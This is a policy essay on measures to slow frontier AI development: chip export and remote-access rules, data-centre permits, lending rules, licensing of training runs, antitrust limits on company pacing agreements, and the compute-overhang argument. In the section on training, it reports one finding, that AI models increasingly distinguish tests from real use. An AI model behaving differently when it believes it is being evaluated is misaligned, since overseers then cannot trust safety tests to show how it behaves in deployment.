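Export controls already work through chips. Until recently, a Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced American chip could rent one in a third country. A new rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security requires a licence to supply chips to a foreign data centre that gives such a company more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was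 using more than 2,000 times that much computing power.

At 40 per cent of their top speed, 750 H100s would take more than ten years to carry out 10²⁶ calculations, and the largest known training run in 2025 used five times as many. The limit therefore rules out frontier training. The limit also counts linked data centres together, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), so a company can't legally avoid it by splitting one run between sites. A company could still rent smaller amounts from many unlinked data centres to run experiments or serve customers.

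The rule took effect on 19 November, and providers that already exceed the limit have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Enforcement depends on knowing who the customer is. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, had already faced allegations of helping to supply restricted chips to China, and the US Commerce Department investigated it for months before placing it on a trade blacklist.

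The rule may also be open to legal challenge. The bureau had previously advised that renting out computing power fell outside its authority and had supported a bill that would have extended that authority. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) concludes that the bureau apparently thought it needed a new law.

Export controls slow China's developers, but they could speed up American ones, because while chips are scarce, American companies can buy some of the manufacturing capacity that would have made chips for China. By May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped, and Nvidia has since halted its H200 shipments to China. To slow American developers, the US government would have to limit sales at home too, which would cost Nvidia far more revenue. Such a limit would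 stop developers' compute from growing but wouldn't reduce it, because they would keep the chips they already had.

Controlling chips can also do harm. Sastry and colleagues warn of threats to privacy, leaks of commercial secrets and too much power in the hands of whoever runs the controls. They recommend exempting small amounts of compute. Strict controls would also give China a stronger reason to build its own chip industry, after which American restrictions would matter less.

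### Power and permits

States and towns can slow the expansion without an act of Congress by refusing planning permission or a grid connection. Lau and colleagues expect the states to move faster than Congress. In November Democrats gained six governorships, and many candidates, both winners and losers, had promised action on data centres and related issues.

Refusing permits for new data centres reduces capacity only after a delay, because sites that already have approval can still open. A large data centre takes one to three years to build, so a refusal in late 2026 mainly reduces capacity in 2028 and 2029.

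Companies can build in another state or country, or generate their own electricity. If Texas refuses a site and Ohio accepts it, the developer loses some time, but the country loses little capacity. A pause affects total compute much more if many states act together or if it covers places with scarce spare power.

A community that refuses a data centre gives up construction work and tax revenue, but avoids some of the strain on its electricity supply. Everyone who uses computing power shares the wider cost of the refusal. A local planner usually can't tell whether a data centre will train a dangerous model or store hospital records, and the company can change how it uses the building later.

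### Finance

Governments could also make it harder to borrow for AI by requiring banks to finance more of each data-centre loan with their shareholders' money, which costs more than deposits or bonds. If shareholders want a 12 per cent return, other funds cost 5 per cent, and regulators double the shareholders' share from 8 to 16 per cent, the bank's cost of funds rises from about 5.6 to 6.1 per cent. An extra half a percentage point would not stop a project that its owner expects to return 12 per cent a year, though much stricter rules might.

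Borrowers can avoid bank rules by selling bonds or shares, or by using private lenders, as Meta did for its Hyperion data centre. The largest companies still fund most of their spending with their own cash, so lending rules would hurt CoreWeave much more than Microsoft and might leave fewer companies in control of the industry. Because developers order compute far ahead, tighter credit would take a year or more to reduce what they could train.

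Disclosure rules would be less burdensome. Regulators could require companies to publish how much of their revenue comes from businesses they have invested in and how much debt they keep off their balance sheets. Investors would then charge more to fund weak companies, but they might lend more willingly to strong ones. Anthropic's huge share sale came weeks after it published its accounts, so disclosure can also strengthen the loop.

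Governments can also refuse to rescue investors. Semafor's *AI stocks fall on valuation concerns* (2025) reports that in November 2025 an OpenAI executive suggested a possible federal "backstop" for the company's infrastructure, and that a White House adviser rejected the idea of "AI bailouts". OpenAI's Sam Altman then said the company didn't want government guarantees. Lenders charge less interest when they expect a rescue, so a believable refusal slows the expansion at no cost to taxpayers. But investors may doubt that any government would keep its word once pensions and growth were at stake.

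### Training

Controls on training could act faster than any of these measures and would target risk more precisely. A government could require developers to get a licence before a training run above a certain size, then let inspectors stop the run if the model failed safety tests. Once the law and the inspectors were in place, refusing a licence would take effect the same day, and data centres could keep serving customers.

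Most American proposals would not require licences. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, sets rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reports for developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. One of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it so that stricter state laws stay in force and developers must disclose and audit their use of AI to build better AI. Those disclosures and audits would give officials information about the research loop, which controls on chips or electricity affect only indirectly. AP mentions another proposal that would require some companies to keep a "kill switch" to stop their systems after a breach.

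A fixed compute threshold becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If they keep improving threefold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train in 2026 will take about 4 × 10²⁴ in 2029, well below a limit set at 10²⁶. Officials would have to lower the threshold regularly and then supervise more companies, including smaller ones. The EU's AI Act already uses a lower threshold, presuming that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses a "systemic risk". Developers could also stay below a limit by improving an existing model, or train in a country that has no limit.

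Audits can catch some of what thresholds miss, but they depend on the auditor's access and on tests that reveal dangerous behaviour. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so passing a test is weaker evidence that a model is safe. Regulators can also make mistakes, either approving a dangerous model or delaying a useful one. The cost of paperwork might also keep out smaller companies, while large developers can afford it.

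### Agreements between companies

Without the antitrust risk, frontier developers could slow down within days if they all agreed to. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide from the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that existing legal exemptions only partly protect developers against a claim that they were restricting output or slowing innovation.

AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He fears that they want to shut out new competitors. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, made a similar criticism.

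Others think no exemption is necessary. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who says the law doesn't prohibit genuine cooperation on safety. OpenAI's chief lobbyist has said the company needs no waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google.

That probably holds for sharing information about an attack, but it may not hold for an agreement on when to train the next model. Official guidance from 2014 lets competitors share technical details of cyber threats, but Mondaq notes that it doesn't settle whether they may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. Companies can ask the Justice Department to review a plan in advance, but a favourable answer wouldn't stop private lawsuits, in which successful plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. Plaintiffs filed one such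 suit on 18 September 2026 against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged pact to slow development, as Hetzscholdt (2026) notes in *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues that AI-safety coordination could become an antitrust problem*.

Congress could avoid much of this difficulty by ordering every large developer to slow down, since a company that obeys a law doesn't need a private deal with its rivals. Congress would then set the terms, which would also answer Gomez's objection to letting a few companies set them. But passing a law would take much longer than reaching an agreement, and an American law wouldn't cover a Chinese developer training in China.

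### Would progress jump when a pause ended?

Opponents of a pause argue that chips would pile up while developers waited, creating a stock of unused computing power called a compute overhang. When the pause ended, developers could use all the chips to train far more powerful models, with no intermediate models for researchers to learn from. If capabilities jumped suddenly as a result, the world might be less prepared than if progress had never paused.

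Developers that can't train better models may earn less and attract less investment, and so buy fewer chips. Governments could also limit the chips themselves.

To compare these cases, suppose governments ban larger training runs for two years. Without a ban, compute grows 2.5-fold a year. Each doubling of compute, or an equivalent gain from better algorithms, adds 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table shows how many points the next frontier model could gain when the ban ends.

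| What happens during the ban | Compute after two years (100 at the start) | Jump from chips alone | Jump if algorithms also improve threefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies buy chips as before | 625 | 12 points | 26 points |
| Weaker investment cuts compute growth to 30% a year | 169 | 3 points | 18 points |
| Governments freeze the stock of chips | 100 | None | 14 points |

Without a ban, models would also gain 26 points over the two years, but in smaller steps. So if companies keep buying chips, the ban makes them go without better products for two years, but they end up where they would have been without it. If investment weakens, they end up about eight months behind that point, and if governments freeze the chips, about 11 months behind.

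Even a complete freeze on chips leaves a large jump, because researchers can keep improving algorithms. The improvement shown in the last column is probably too large, since researchers with fewer chips couldn't run as many experiments, and no one could test new methods at full scale. Still, a government that feared a jump would have to watch algorithms as well as chips.

The length of the pause affects which case is most realistic. Anthropic and its rivals have already ordered chips for years ahead, so a six-month pause would hardly reduce deliveries. But the overhang would be small, because compute would grow by only 58 per cent, which is worth 3 points. During a pause of several years, investors would have time to cut back, and older chips would wear out or lose much of their value. The overhang objection is therefore strongest for a pause of a year or two, when chips from earlier orders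 would still be arriving.

Even then, investment might not weaken. Businesses could keep finding new uses for existing models, and their spending might pay for more chips throughout the pause. Developers could use those chips for training when the pause ended.

Governments could prevent most of the jump by lifting the ban gradually. In the first case, if they let the largest permitted run double every six months, developers would need about 16 months to use all the extra chips. Researchers could study each new model before the next one arrived. Enforcing the limit would take the same inspections as the original ban, and governments would have to continue them when developers were most impatient to start.

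### Is it cheaper to act early?

The longer governments wait, the more people stand to lose from a slowdown. On current plans and forecasts, freezing the four largest hyperscalers' investment in 2027 would interrupt about 43 per cent more spending than freezing it in 2026. By 2027, more pension funds will own AI shares and more builders will depend on data centres.

Delay could also make restrictions less effective. Limits on new chips would slow AI now because its progress still depends on them. But if the research loop became self-sustaining, a government would have to take away existing chips or restrict the research itself.

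But an early limit can be badly designed. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too soon may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for proof may leave society exposed. The 2023 open letter, which proposed GPT-4 as the limit, illustrates the first danger. Small, cheap models like Phi 4 overtook GPT-4 on some tests within two years, so a permanent limit would soon have covered models that many companies could train. Enforcing it would have meant inspecting a large part of the software industry.

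An early slowdown would also have had less public support. The Hugging Face attack and the other incidents of 2026 gave politicians evidence they lacked in 2023, and further incidents may persuade some of the Republicans whose votes a new law would need. Waiting for more incidents is dangerous, because the next one could do much more damage.

The case for early action is clearest for preparations that governments can make before deciding whether to slow AI. A chip register, trained inspectors and clear legal powers take years to put in place but cost very little compared with a halt in investment. They would also let officials target later restrictions at the riskiest training runs. Without them, a government that needed to act within weeks might have to cut power to whole data centres, including those that handle hospital records and bank payments.
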